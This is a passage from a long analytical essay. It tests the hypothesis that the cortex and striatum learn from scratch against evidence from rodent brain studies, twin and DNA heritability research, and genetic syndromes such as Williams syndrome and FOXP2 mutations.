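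The lesion studies can't distinguish these explanations because they tested adult rats that already groomed. A better experiment would silence the dorsolateral striatum in pups just before they produce their first grooming chains. If their chains were no worse than those of other pups, the adult striatum's role would probably be learned. If the pups could make the movements but not put them in order, that role would probably be innate. It would also help to know whether the exact order benefits the animal, since Byrnes's definition concerns useful outputs and a rat might get just as clean by grooming in a different order.

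The grooming studies make Byrnes's claim less secure for the dorsal striatum than for the cerebellum. They don't prove that the dorsal striatum begins with useful content, and it clearly learns. But Byrnes can't treat it as a minor exception, because it is central to his account of how animals learn from reward.

### Hunting, aggression and the edge of the striatum

Byrnes's extended striatum also includes the lateral septum and part of the amygdala. He groups these with the caudate and putamen because they appear to share an embryonic origin and contain medium spiny neurons, and he suspects that they all run a similar learning algorithm. He calls this idea "striatal uniformity" and says he has found no review of the evidence for it.

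Some of these regions can trigger complex behaviours. In 2017, Wenfei Han and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the central amygdala of mice. The animals chased and bit crickets, and also attacked sticks and bottle caps. Connections from the central amygdala to the periaqueductal grey controlled the pursuit, and connections to the lower brainstem controlled the biting. When Hong, Kim and Anderson (2014) strongly stimulated inhibitory neurons in the medial amygdala, mice attacked. Weaker stimulation could make them mount or groom another mouse.

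These experiments show that the amygdala can set off the behaviours, but not that it recognizes prey or rivals innately. A Thought Assessor that had learned to predict hunting would also need a connection to the hunting circuits, and activating it artificially might make the mouse hunt. The evidence would count against Byrnes only if it showed that the neurons respond correctly to a suitable target the first time the animal encounters one, and that the animal's reaction depends on them.

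The medial amygdala comes closer to meeting that condition. Choi and colleagues (2005) found that a gene active during development marks neurons there that respond to odours from the opposite sex and connect to parts of the hypothalamus involved in reproduction. Other medial amygdala neurons respond to predator odours and connect to areas involved in defence. This looks more like innate wiring than a general learning system. The medial amygdala can also learn. Li and colleagues (2017) reported that its activity patterns distinguish males from females more clearly after a mouse has mated.

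The case for reclassifying the medial amygdala is therefore fairly good, and Byrnes already thought he would probably reclassify it. Yao and colleagues found that some neurons in the striatal part of the amygdala resemble those at the front of the hypothalamus, which supports the change whether or not it helps save the hypothesis. The change would affect only a tiny fraction of the brain's volume.

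The central amygdala would be harder for Byrnes to move into the Steering Subsystem, because he would need another place for some of his learned predictors. It sends signals to brainstem areas that control freezing, heart rate and other bodily reactions, so it is a natural place for the Thought Assessors that predict such reactions. It also changes with experience, since Li, Penzo and colleagues (2013) found that learning to fear a sound strengthened connections onto one group of its neurons. The central amygdala might contain both learning-from-scratch and Steering Subsystem circuits, or it might start with useful connections and then modify them, which his definition of learning from scratch excludes.

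The lateral septum is a weaker counterexample because it seems to restrain aggression more than trigger it. Brady and Nauta (1953) found that rats became unusually aggressive and easily startled after damage to the septal area. Wong and colleagues (2016) interrupted male mice's attacks by activating connections from the lateral septum to the hypothalamus. The hypothalamus could generate the attack while the septum learned when to suppress it. The results would be the same if this suppression were innate, and distinguishing the two explanations would require testing the circuit in mice that had never met a rival.

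## Twin and genomic studies of personality, intelligence and moral values

Behaviour geneticists study the origins of traits such as a liking for order or a dislike of risk by comparing relatives, since nobody can silence part of a person's brain from birth to see what changes. They find that genes account for some of the differences among people in nearly every trait they measure, including political attitudes. Geoffrey Miller thinks this contradicts shard theory, but whether it does depends on what heritability measures.

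### The twin method

Identical twins share practically all their genes. Fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home. Suppose researchers give many pairs a personality test, and the scores correlate at 0.50 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins. The gap of 0.25 comes from the half of the genetic variation that only identical twins share, so doubling it gives the effect of all the variation:

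heritability = 2 × (0.50 − 0.25) = 0.50

In this example, genes explain the whole correlation between identical twins, so the shared home contributes nothing to it. The other half of the variation comes from whatever makes identical twins differ, such as accidents, different friends and errors in the test.

The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- Identical twins do not have more similar surroundings merely because they are identical. In *Heritability*, a long explainer, Byrnes points out that parents may still treat them more alike. If they do so because the twins behave alike, the effect properly counts as genetic.
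- Parents do not choose partners who resemble them. If they do, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes, and the formula gives too low a figure.
- The effects of genes add up. If a trait depends on particular pairs of genes, fraternal twins share only about a quarter of those pairs. The correlations might then be 0.50 and 0.125, and the formula would give 0.75, although genes explain only half of the variation.
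- Twins do not influence each other.

The last assumption can fail badly. Card, Rothstein and Yi (2026), in *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes*, studied the earnings of 44,500 pairs of American twins. They estimated a heritability of 0.21 for the part of a person's pay that depends on how generous the employer is. But some twins apparently like to work together, and when the researchers left out pairs who had worked at the same firm, the estimate fell to 0.07, which they could not distinguish from zero.

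### What the estimates are

The largest summary of twin research, by Tinca Polderman and colleagues (2015), covers 17,804 traits from 2,748 publications and more than 14 million twin pairs, and found an average heritability of 0.49. For the same studies, Card and colleagues give averages of 0.47 for cognitive traits and 0.31 for social values. Live Science's *1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five* reports that twin studies put the heritability of personality at roughly 0.50.

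Estimates of genetic influence on political attitudes are similar. Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025) report in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* that earlier studies estimated that genes account for 30% to 50% of the differences in authoritarianism, by which they mean a preference for security, convention and obedience. The estimate was about 30% for social dominance orientation, the preference for a society in which some groups rank above others.

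The evidence on moral values is thinner. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. Schermer and colleagues (2008) found genetic effects on nine of the ten, with heritabilities from 0.11 to 0.38. In *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, Knafo and Spinath questioned 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11. They estimated heritabilities of 0.34 for how much children prefer tradition and safety to new experiences, and 0.49 for how much they put others' welfare before their own success. But *Values in Middle Childhood* (2016), a study of seven-year-old twins in Israel, found no genetic effect on how much children value new experiences and independence.

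Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory traces moral judgment to a few intuitive concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty. *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* reports that the only direct test published before it found little evidence that these concerns are heritable. A reanalysis designed to inflate the result, for example by dropping questions on which fraternal twins agreed at least as much as identical twins, still produced estimates of only about 0.12 to 0.24. Haidt, who had reviewed an early version of the original study, objects on the website of his book *The Righteous Mind* that its first wave of twin data had measurement problems, and poor measurement does make heritability look low. *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that a more recent twin study by Timothy Bates did find a genetic influence on whether people lean towards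 utilitarian or Kantian ethics.

### Estimates from DNA

Researchers can now estimate heritability without twins, by measuring how much more alike strangers are when they happen to share slightly more genetic variants. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to the complete genomes of 347,630 people in the UK, and compared the result with an estimate based on how closely relatives in the same database resembled one another.

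| Trait | Estimate from relatives | Estimate from unrelated people's DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Years of education | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood) | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Across 34 traits, the DNA accounted for about 88% of the heritability that the researchers had estimated from relatives. Earlier DNA studies had mostly looked at common variants and found much less heritability than twin studies, a gap known as missing heritability. The new study found some of the missing heritability in rare variants, but its estimates from relatives were well below those from most twin studies.

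The geneticist Sasha Gusev concludes in *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* that twin studies have been wrong. He compares three molecular methods, two of which use differences within families. One of these relies on some sibling pairs sharing more of their variable genes than others, around an average of half. All three methods give an average heritability of about 0.30 across traits, roughly half the figure from twins. Gusev adds that estimates for intelligence and education are especially prone to error. The DNA estimates for these two traits fell from between 0.48 and 0.61 to between 0.32 and 0.34 when researchers adjusted for ancestry and birthplace within Britain, since people from one district share both ancestors and schools.

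Scott Alexander argues the opposing case in *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*. The volunteers took a very short intelligence test, and correcting for its unreliability raises the estimate to about 0.55. He doesn't think that settles the matter, because the study's figures for blood pressure and blood cells were also far below those from twins. The usual explanations for inflated twin estimates don't work well for those traits, since few people choose a partner by white blood cell count. Education is the clearest case on Gusev's side. Gusev reports in *Book Review* that the direct effects of common variants on the people who carry them explain only 4% to 7% of the differences in education.

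The gap is even wider for personality. *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (Schwaba et al., 2026) combined data from 46 groups of participants, with 611,037 to 1.14 million people for each trait. According to Nature Asia (2026), common genetic variants explained 7.4% to 10.6% of the differences between people. Social sorting is unlikely to have produced these associations, because the effects were the same within families as between strangers. Michel Nivard, one of the researchers, told Live Science that twins may rate their personalities as similar for reasons unrelated to genes, and that rare variants may also matter. Byrnes attributes most of the personality gap to combinations of genes, which a method that adds up single variants would miss.

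Eric Turkheimer, a psychologist who has studied twins for decades, agrees with Gusev that twin estimates were inflated. But he argues in *Missing Heritability Revisited* that the numbers are the least important part of the problem. A heritability belongs to a trait in a particular population at a particular time, so a better method would not reveal a single true value. He considers it more serious that researchers know almost nothing about how genetic differences lead to differences in behaviour. Learning from scratch is a claim about that process, so it has to explain how genes affect behaviour whether heritability is 0.30 or 0.60.

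### Miller's argument against shard theory

Miller's 2022 essay argues that if people's values grew from a few simple rewards that are the same in everyone, differences in values should come from family, culture and experience. Behaviour geneticists instead find that genes influence almost every value that researchers can measure reliably, and that growing up in the same home makes little difference. Miller counts personality traits as values, since extraverts find company more rewarding than introverts do. He also counts addictions, which are heritable too. Behaviour is also heritable in other animals. A 2019 analysis of 476 estimates from many species found an average heritability of 0.24 for behaviours such as aggression, exploration and parenting.

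Miller reads shard theory as implying that genes set up the reward system before birth and experience does the rest. If so, heritability should be highest in infancy and fall as experience accumulates. But the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, according to a 2014 review. Miller also lists heritable traits that cannot appear until later in life, such as how people vote, invest and bring up their children.

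Shard theory's original essay was open to this reading because it called the innate reward circuitry "crude" and said little about why two people in similar circumstances come to value different things.

### What genes could vary in a learner

One of shard theory's authors replied that the theory had never contradicted such findings. His rough guess was that genes explain about half of the differences in values. In his view, the theory limits how genes can have this effect and conflicts only with extreme genetic determinism.

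When another reader raised twin studies, Turner had given the example of mathematical skill. It is heritable, but human ancestors had no use for algebra, so evolution is unlikely to have built in any mathematical knowledge. Genes might instead give some people better learning settings in the brain regions that usually come to handle mathematics, or slightly change the random wiring there.

Byrnes goes further in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*. He believes that people learn their goals from scratch, and that this naturally leads to personality being substantially heritable. People inherit different reward functions, so the same experience pleases one person and bores another. As they change homes, jobs and relationships over the years, they try many ways of living and tend to keep those that suit their own reward function. A teenager with an innate leaning towards authoritarian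 ideas may never have heard them at home, but will probably come across them as an adult and find them appealing.

This also explains why parents have so little lasting influence. A child's brain may reward a defiant thought thousands of times a day, at the moment the child thinks it, whereas a parent can offer praise only a few times a day, cannot see the child's thoughts, and may praise in a way the child dislikes. Byrnes accepts that some things learned early last, such as regional accents and certain phobias.

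Genes can also influence values through the body. A commenter on Byrnes's essay imagined someone who inherits a small, weak build. Aggressive people and rough sports are more dangerous for this person, who therefore learns to be more fearful. That fearfulness would count as heritable in a twin study even if the person's brain were no different from anyone else's at birth.

These replies show that a learner without innate concepts can have heritable values, but they explain particular values less well. Byrnes calls it an important open question what kind of reward function could make someone sympathetic to authoritarianism. An inherited sensitivity to threat is an obvious guess, but nobody has shown how it would lead to a political opinion.

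### A population of blank learners

Suppose that learners start with no preferences, and that each inherits one number, *w*, which determines how rewarding it finds company on average. Across the population, *w* has a variance of 1. Identical twins have the same *w*, and the correlation in *w* between fraternal twins is 0.50.

Whenever a learner spends an evening in company, it receives a reward equal to *w* plus luck, which depends on who else was there. Luck has a variance of 9 and is independent from one evening to the next and from one twin to the other. The learner's preference for company is simply the average of all the rewards it has had so far. After *n* evenings, luck has partly averaged out and contributes a variance of only 9/*n*, so:

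heritability = 1 / (1 + 9/*n*) = *n* / (*n* + 9)

| Evenings in company | Correlation, identical twins | Correlation, fraternal twins | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

A twin researcher who tested these learners after nine evenings would get the same correlations as in the personality test example. Heritability also rises with age, although *w* never changes and the learners acquire all their preferences from experience. Miller's inference about age therefore fails. More experience doesn't have to reduce the influence of genes, because a learner needs experience to discover what its reward function favours.

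Now suppose the model includes parents, who make the first nine evenings better or worse by the same amount for both twins, and that this amount has a variance of 1 across families. The parents' influence accounts for a third of the differences in preference after nine evenings, but only about 5% after 36, because the first nine are then only a quarter of the evenings being averaged.

The model favors Byrnes's position by assuming that bad luck averages out. A war or a chronic illness can affect every evening for years, and if the model included such lasting luck, heritability would level off at a lower figure.

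Some researchers already look for inherited settings of this sort behind people's choices. *An Analysis of Heritability in Preferences Using Behavioral Models of Decision Making* describes an experiment in which adult twins made decisions about risk, uncertainty and delay. The researchers fitted a mathematical model of choice and estimated the heritability of its parameters, rather than treating each decision as a trait.

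### Does heritability really rise with age?

DNA studies, which don't rely on twins, also support the rise in genetic influence on cognitive ability with age. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many variants to predict a trait. King's College London's *Charting child development using adult polygenic scores* describes research that followed more than 10,000 people from about age 2 to 26. A score based on intelligence and education predicted little of the difference in cognitive ability at age 2 but about 12% by early adulthood. University of Bristol's *Links between genetics and cognition change across childhood* reports that common variants become more closely linked to cognition as children grow, while the link with rare variants fades.

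Part of this increase may arise because researchers build the scores from variants that predict adult ability, which may leave out variants that matter mainly in toddlers. Social advantages that run in families could also inflate the predictions, though probably not by much for cognition. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* reports a score that explains 16.4% of the differences in cognitive ability between people and is almost 90% as strong when researchers compare siblings. Scores for education hold up less well. In *Developmental Correlates of Epigenetic and Polygenic Indices of Cognition and Educational Attainment*, one lost about half its power to predict cognition when researchers compared fraternal twins.

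The evidence for values is mixed. Earlier twin studies found almost no genetic influence on political conservatism in adolescents but a substantial one after about age 21, which fits the idea that people settle into views that suit them once they leave home. Kandler and colleagues expected the same pattern for authoritarianism and social dominance. They compared twins aged about 15, 21 and 27 from 1,440 German families, along with their siblings and parents, and found no significant increase in genetic influence. For authoritarianism, the influence of surroundings that only the twins shared increased instead. Each scale had four questions and wasn't very reliable, so the study could have missed a modest increase in genetic influence.

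A second result is harder for Byrnes to explain. If people drift towards views that suit their genes, genes should help to predict who changes their mind and in which direction. *Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes* (2024) followed twins over time and attributed changes in their social ideology to the shared environment alone, and in their economic ideology to both shared and individual experiences. PsyPost's *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology* explains that genes affected where people started but not how they changed. Most of the drift might have happened before the study began, but without evidence of that, the finding counts against Byrnes's account of political attitudes. It doesn't count against learning from scratch, because inherited rewards could have most of their effect early. Similarly, Miller himself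 notes that the heritability of personality falls slightly with age instead of rising.

### What heritability leaves out

Heritability concerns differences between people, so it can be zero for a trait that genes fully determine. Byrnes uses the number of arms as an example. Genes build arms, but nearly everyone has two, and most exceptions are due to accidents. In the model above, if every learner had the same *w*, the heritability of liking company would be zero, even though they all liked company because of their genes. An innate fear of snakes or love of one's children that was identical in everyone would also have zero heritability. Low heritability for moral foundations therefore doesn't show that people learn them, just as high heritability for authoritarianism doesn't show that it is inborn.

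A heritability estimate can also be high for reasons unrelated to the brain's initial wiring. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a society that starves, bullies and excludes red-haired children. Their test scores would fall, and genes for red hair would look like genes for low intelligence.

Twin studies rule out the theory that children are all alike at birth and get their values from parents and culture, because identical twins would then resemble each other no more than fraternal twins do. Byrnes and Turner don't hold that theory. Miller's evidence is a good reason for shard theory to include inherited differences in reward and learning, but it can't distinguish a cortex with innate values from one that learns under inherited rewards. For example, a preset liking for company that matured slowly could produce the same figures as the blank learners.

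### Heritable anatomy

The brain scans that Miller cites show genetic influence on the insulation of nerve fibres and on the connections between areas of the cortex. Both are compatible with wiring that is random only "locally". The scans also come mostly from people with years of experience, so some of the similarity between identical twins may result from similar lives.

Anatomy and ability need not be equally heritable. *Brain asymmetry and its association with inattention and heritability during neurodevelopment* compared 304 identical and 424 fraternal pairs of American child twins. Genes accounted for 34% to 61% of the variation in cognitive scores, but less than 24% of the variation in how much the depth of one temporal-lobe groove differed between the left and right sides. This asymmetry is only one feature of one region. A twin study could test whether local connections are random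 only by comparing the connections between matching cells in identical twins.

### Where the relevant genes act

Knowing which cells use the genes behind a trait would be more informative than another estimate of its heritability. If inherited differences in values arise mainly from the reward function, many of the relevant variants should affect the hypothalamus and brainstem. If those differences arise from how well people learn, the variants should affect the cortex, striatum and cerebellum.

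In 2018, Jeanne Savage and colleagues analysed data from 269,867 people and found that genes associated with intelligence are especially active in the medium spiny neurons of the striatum and the main excitatory cells of the hippocampus. The same year, Mats Nagel and colleagues studied neuroticism in 449,484 people and also found a link to medium spiny neurons, as well as to cells that produce serotonin and immature cells that will produce dopamine. Serotonin and dopamine neurons are mostly in the brainstem, and both chemicals affect how an animal responds to reward and threat. This early evidence is roughly what Byrnes would predict, since it links intelligence to learning systems and neuroticism partly to the systems that steer them.

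A gene's activity in the cortex is weak evidence about whether the cortex learns from scratch, because where a gene is active doesn't reveal what it does. A variant that acts in the cortex might change the learning rate, for example by altering how quickly synapses strengthen throughout life, which is compatible with Byrnes's hypothesis. It might instead preset some connections, which would conflict with the hypothesis. Most genes are also active in many kinds of cell. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to know when a variant acts and what it changes.

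A genetic variant that guided fine connections in one small patch of cortex before birth and shifted a single value in adults would be much harder for Byrnes to explain. Researchers would still have to rule out an indirect effect. They could measure how strongly carriers respond to various rewards and how fast they learn, and check whether differences in these traits account for the shift.

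## Evidence from genetic syndromes

A single common genetic variant usually has such a small effect on a trait that researchers struggle to trace how it works. Losing a whole stretch of a chromosome can have a much larger effect, and some of the resulting syndromes reliably produce a distinctive personality or set of abilities. If everyone with a certain deletion is unusually sociable, the missing genes might normally help build an innate social circuit in the cortex. But the deletion might instead alter the reward function, the settings of the learning algorithm or the signals from the senses, any of which would change how even a cortex that learned everything from scratch developed. The syndrome is therefore evidence against learning from scratch only if those explanations fail.

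A rare form of deafness shows how indirect a gene's effect can be. *Development itself is the key to understanding developmental disorders* (Karmiloff-Smith, 1998) describes a Costa Rican family in which half the members begin to lose their hearing at about age 10. The gene responsible helps to assemble actin, which forms the fibres that keep cells rigid, though the press announced it as a gene for hearing. The family's faulty version works well enough in most of the body, but the hair cells of the inner ear fail because they are especially sensitive to a loss of rigidity.

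### Williams syndrome

*Modeling Williams syndrome from a neurodevelopmental perspective* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that about one newborn in 7,500 has Williams syndrome. People with the syndrome lack one copy of 26 to 28 neighbouring genes at 7q11.23, on chromosome 7. They are strikingly eager for company, though they often find it hard to keep friends, and many are anxious or have phobias. Their average IQ is between 50 and 60, and they do especially badly at spatial tasks, such as matching lines by slope. Yet many speak fluently and score in the normal range on face recognition tests.

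Steven Pinker saw this unevenness as evidence of innate specialization. He contrasted Williams syndrome with specific language impairment (SLI), in which children have trouble with grammar despite otherwise normal intelligence. Karmiloff-Smith (2001), in *Elementary, my dear Watson, the clue is in the genes*, quotes Pinker calling the "genetic double dissociation" striking, because the genes involved in SLI impair grammar and spare intelligence, while those involved in Williams syndrome do the reverse. If separate genes built a grammar circuit and a spatial circuit in the cortex, each with useful content, the cortex would not learn from scratch.

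### The gene behind the friendliness

One of the missing genes, GTF2I, seems to matter most for sociability. It codes for a protein that regulates many other genes. *The sociability spectrum*, a 2020 review, reports that people whose deletion spares only GTF2I have the spatial difficulties and facial features of the syndrome but are not unusually sociable. *Consistent hypersocial behavior in mice carrying a deletion of Gtf2i* (Martin, Iceberg and Allaf, 2017) found that mice with only one copy of the gene are also unusually sociable, using tests that included how hard a mouse would work for social contact.

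In 2019 researchers at MIT and Tel Aviv University removed the gene only from the excitatory neurons of the mouse forebrain, which are mostly in the cortex and hippocampus. These mice spent more time with a stranger than normal mice did, and they were more anxious in open spaces. The increased friendliness is difficult for Byrnes to explain, because he expects the innate circuits for social drives to be in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the deletion was confined to neurons that he thinks learn from scratch.

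In the cortex of these mice, 70% of the genes that were less active than normal were involved in myelin, the insulation that speeds up signals along nerve fibres. Their myelin was thinner than normal, and signals took longer to cross between the hemispheres. A dose of 4-aminopyridine, a drug that improves conduction, brought the mice's interest in strangers down to normal. Two weeks of clemastine, which promotes the growth of myelin, had the same effect. A few samples of frontal cortex from people with Williams syndrome also had thin myelin.

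Conduction speed is a general physical property of the brain and carries no information about other mice. Repairing myelin can also make a mouse more sociable. *ANKS1B encoded AIDA-1 regulates social behaviors by controlling oligodendrocyte function* (2023) reports that clemastine did so in a different mutant that had shown no preference for company. Both results suggest that poor myelination disrupts social behaviour without specifying its content. They don't show whether the disrupted behaviour was learned.

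Myelin may not be the whole explanation. In *Deletion of Gtf2i via Systemic Administration of AAV-PHP.eB Virus Increases Social Behavior*, Ophir, Levy and colleagues (2023) used a virus to remove Gtf2i from excitatory neurons a day or two after birth. These mice also became more sociable and anxious, but the researchers found no change in cortical thickness or myelin gene activity. Losing the gene therefore affects sociability even when the gene was present throughout gestation. The loss could still act by changing the wiring, because a mouse's cortex forms most of its synapses after birth.

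A learning-from-scratch account could explain the friendliness in a few ways. A cortex with poorly timed signals might be slower to learn caution or to lose interest in a new companion. The full deletion might also change what people find rewarding. *Brain Monoamine Deficits in the CD Mouse Model of Williams–Beuren Syndrome* (2025) reports that mice with the full deletion have low levels of monoamines, chemicals that include dopamine and serotonin. *Social feedback enhances learning in Williams syndrome* (2023) found that people with the syndrome learn better when the feedback is social, as one would expect if they find other people's reactions especially rewarding. But the deletion doesn't strengthen every social response. *Unaltered empathy-related behaviors in Williams–Beuren syndrome mouse models* (So, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found no change in how the mice responded to another's distress.

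None of these experiments examined what the cortex does before it has learned. The mice in the 2019 study were at least 23 days old when the researchers tested them, so they had spent weeks with other mice. If pups raised without any contact with other mice were too friendly at their first meeting, and this depended on cortical neurons that already responded selectively to other mice, Byrnes would find the result much harder to explain.

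### Dogs and wolves

The same stretch of DNA may have helped turn wolves into dogs. *The sociability spectrum* describes a comparison of wolves with 85 dog breeds that pointed to this region, and a follow-up that linked dogs' sociability to variants in GTF2I and its neighbour GTF2IRD1. *WBSCR Locus*, a 2025 review, reports that four of 89 structural variants (inserted, missing or rearranged pieces of DNA) in the region were associated with how much attention dogs pay to people. *Canine hyper-sociability structural variants associated with altered three-dimensional chromatin state* (Tandon, Kubinyi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the dog variants are associated with differences in how the surrounding DNA folds, which can change how active nearby genes are.

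If these associations are causal, selection made dogs care more about company partly by changing the activity of a few regulatory genes. That would be one answer to Turner's question of what selection changes in the brain. Genes would not need to locate the concept of a friend, because each dog could still learn whom to be attached to. But the dog studies don't identify in which cells the variants act, so an innate social circuit remains possible.

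### Infants with a different profile

Karmiloff-Smith, a developmental psychologist and one of Elman's co-authors on *Rethinking Innateness*, objected that Pinker's argument assumes newborns have the same strengths and weaknesses as adults. Unlike an adult whose brain was normal until a stroke took away one ability, a child with Williams syndrome has developed every ability in a brain that was unusual from the start.

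Her team tested the assumption by comparing people with Williams syndrome and people with Down syndrome. They showed infants pairs of pictures, each showing two objects, then changed one picture to show three. They also tested how well infants understood words.

| Ability | Infants | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Those with Williams syndrome noticed the change, and those with Down syndrome did not | People with Down syndrome are better at arithmetic |
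| Language | Both groups were equally delayed | People with Williams syndrome are far ahead |

Adults can also get good scores by using an unusual method. People with Williams syndrome did as well as other people when matching faces by a single feature, such as the eyes, but performed at chance when they had to use the arrangement of the features. Most people recognize upside-down faces less well than upright ones, but people with the syndrome recognize both equally well. They seem to reach normal scores by comparing faces feature by feature.

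In her 1998 article, Karmiloff-Smith suggested how the adult profile might develop. Infants with Williams syndrome spend far more time than others on faces and speech, so more of the growing brain may become devoted to processing them. She also described an artificial network with two channels that received the same images but differed in how quickly their activity changed. After training, the fast channel represented where objects were and the slow one represented what they were. The slight difference in timing was enough to produce this specialization, but a scientist who saw only the trained network might have concluded that it had started with two specialized modules.

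Karmiloff-Smith was also sceptical about the genetic explanation of the spatial problems. Geneticists had attributed them to the loss of a single gene, LIMK1, after studying a family with a small deletion. Chen and colleagues report that eight of the ten family members with the deletion had poor spatial skills. But Karmiloff-Smith and her colleagues examined four other people who lacked a copy of LIMK1, and none had the Williams profile. One of them, a girl of above-average intelligence, was missing 13 of the 17 genes then known in the region. Chen and colleagues report that people whose deletions don't include GTF2I and GTF2IRD1 have better spatial skills, and a normal volume in a part of the parietal cortex important for those skills. Byrnes allows genes to determine the size of a cortical area, so this finding doesn't require innate spatial knowledge.

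Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith, in *Can Developmental Disorders Reveal the Component Parts of the Human Language Faculty?*, add that the impairments in these disorders divide language more finely than genes could. This is close to Byrnes's position, and Karmiloff-Smith also thought that evolution had equipped the neocortex more with a strong capacity to learn than with prior knowledge. But her infant studies are better evidence against Pinker's inference than against innate content. Genes could build a grammar circuit that matures at age three, and infants would then show no sign of it. Noticing a third object is also a different skill from arithmetic, so the two tests may not measure the same ability at different ages.

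Later research supports the late start in language more clearly than it does the comparison with Down syndrome. *Early Communicative Development in Williams Syndrome* (2023) cites infants who began to babble at about 17 months and say words at about 22 months, both roughly a year late. *Communicative Development Inventories (CDIs) in etiologically diverse developmental conditions*, a 2026 review, describes two studies of toddlers' vocabulary, one of which found that those with Down syndrome knew more words and the other that those with Williams syndrome did.

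### Logical words

Achimova, Musolino and colleagues (2026) make the best recent case for the nativist reading in *Logic and felicity in the face of intellectual disability*. They tested 32 adults with Williams syndrome on words such as "some", "all" and "or". In one task, a voice predicted that all the clouds in an animation would turn grey, and the participants judged whether it had been right. They answered correctly 86% of the time for "not all" and at least 90% for the other terms, compared with 99% for other adults. In a second task, the adults with Williams syndrome chose the better of two descriptions more than 90% of the time.

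Achimova and colleagues argue that a good memory for speech can't explain why the participants understood the logical meaning of "some", which is "some and possibly all". People rarely say "some" when they know that "all" is true, so a learner who merely memorized how others used the word would miss this meaning. The researchers think that people with the syndrome acquire language in the usual way but more slowly, and that their progress may stop in adolescence. People with the syndrome would then master whatever children normally learn early. The researchers see this as consistent with dedicated brain structures for language that can develop despite other difficulties.

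The results count against the idea that people with Williams syndrome only imitate fluent speech. They are weaker evidence for innate content, because ordinary speech offers clues to the logical meaning. Someone who hears "If some of the eggs are broken, take the box back" will understand that the instruction also applies if all of them are. The participants were adults who had had many years to learn from such sentences. Achimova and colleagues also concede that the old contrast between spared language and impaired spatial ability has weakened, since both seem to develop along the normal course, but more slowly.

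### Prader-Willi syndrome

Prader-Willi syndrome fits Byrnes's division of the brain more easily. *The Role of the Arcuate Nucleus in Regulating Hunger and Satiety* (2025) explains that the syndrome arises when certain genes on chromosome 15, which are normally active only in the copy inherited from the father, are missing or inactive. Affected babies feed poorly. At about age four they develop an extreme appetite and are likely to become obese unless someone controls their access to food. Many also have temper outbursts, obsessive behaviour and learning disabilities.

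The hypothalamus is the main suspected cause of overeating in Prader–Willi syndrome. According to *Hyperphagia in Prader–Willi syndrome*, a 2026 review, patients' hypothalamus is smaller than normal, their cortex responds weakly to signs of fullness, and deeper brain regions respond too strongly to food. The exact mechanism is uncertain. *Patient advocacy group perspectives on treatment priorities and clinical trials* (2026) reports that some researchers think food is too rewarding for these patients, while others think the feeling of fullness fails.

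Either fault would change what the Steering Subsystem rewards. A cortex that learned from scratch would then come to value anything that led to food, such as a key to the kitchen, although no gene refers to keys. The cortex's weak response could result from the faulty signals it receives. Byrnes's theory would be harder to defend if restoring the missing genes in the hypothalamus left the hunger unchanged, while restoring them only in the cortex cured it before the patient had time to learn. For now, the syndrome illustrates his theory well but doesn't test it well, because an evolutionary psychologist would also expect hunger to depend on the hypothalamus.

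### The KE family

About half the members of the KE family, which researchers have followed over three generations, have a mutation in one copy of the FOXP2 gene. *The distinct and overlapping phenotypic spectra of FOXP1 and FOXP2* describes the affected members' main difficulty as learning and producing sequences of mouth movements. They also have trouble understanding speech and writing, and have a lower average IQ than their unaffected relatives. Larger movements are mostly normal, according to *Differential effects of Foxp2 disruption in distinct motor circuits*, but affected members are worse at tapping out rhythms.

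Several brain regions differ in the affected members of the KE family, who have a damaged FOXP2 gene. *The importance of deep speech phenotyping for neurodevelopmental and genetic disorders* reports that their caudate, part of the striatum, is about 75% of its normal size and overactive during speech, and that activity is unusual in Broca's area, a region of the frontal cortex important for speech. Argyropoulos, Watkins and colleagues (2018), in *Neocerebellar Crus I Abnormalities Associated with a Speech and Language Disorder*, also found differences in the cerebellum. The pattern varies among people with a damaged FOXP2 gene. *Early neuroimaging markers of FOXP2 intragenic deletion* describes an eight-year-old boy with a smaller striatum and hippocampus, whose brain only partly resembled those of the KE family.

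*Whole-exome sequencing supports genetic heterogeneity in childhood apraxia of speech* reports that FOXP2 is active in the deep layers of the cortex, the medium spiny neurons of the striatum and the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum. All three belong to Byrnes's Learning Subsystem, so the mutation might impair the ability to learn rapid sequences. Speech would suffer most because it requires fast and precise movements. *Retinoic Acid Signaling* suggests that some of the family's problems with grammar and vocabulary could result from the problem with speech, since people who can't form words properly may also have trouble rehearsing them silently.

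Trouble with hearing could affect grammar in a similar way. Karmiloff-Smith proposed that some children with SLI are slow to process rapid changes in sound and so miss short grammatical endings. She cited research in which training with sounds alone improved grammar. But some adolescents and adults with SLI have no detectable problem with sounds. She thought they might have outgrown the problem after it had already impaired their grammar, which is possible but hard to test without following children from infancy.

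The KE mutation is present from conception, so it could have altered the initial wiring of these structures as well as their ability to learn. To separate these effects, researchers would need to switch the gene off in animals after the early wiring had formed. A mutation that removed a single rule of grammar but left speech, hearing and other sequence learning intact would be much stronger evidence against the learning-from-scratch hypothesis.

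### Autism

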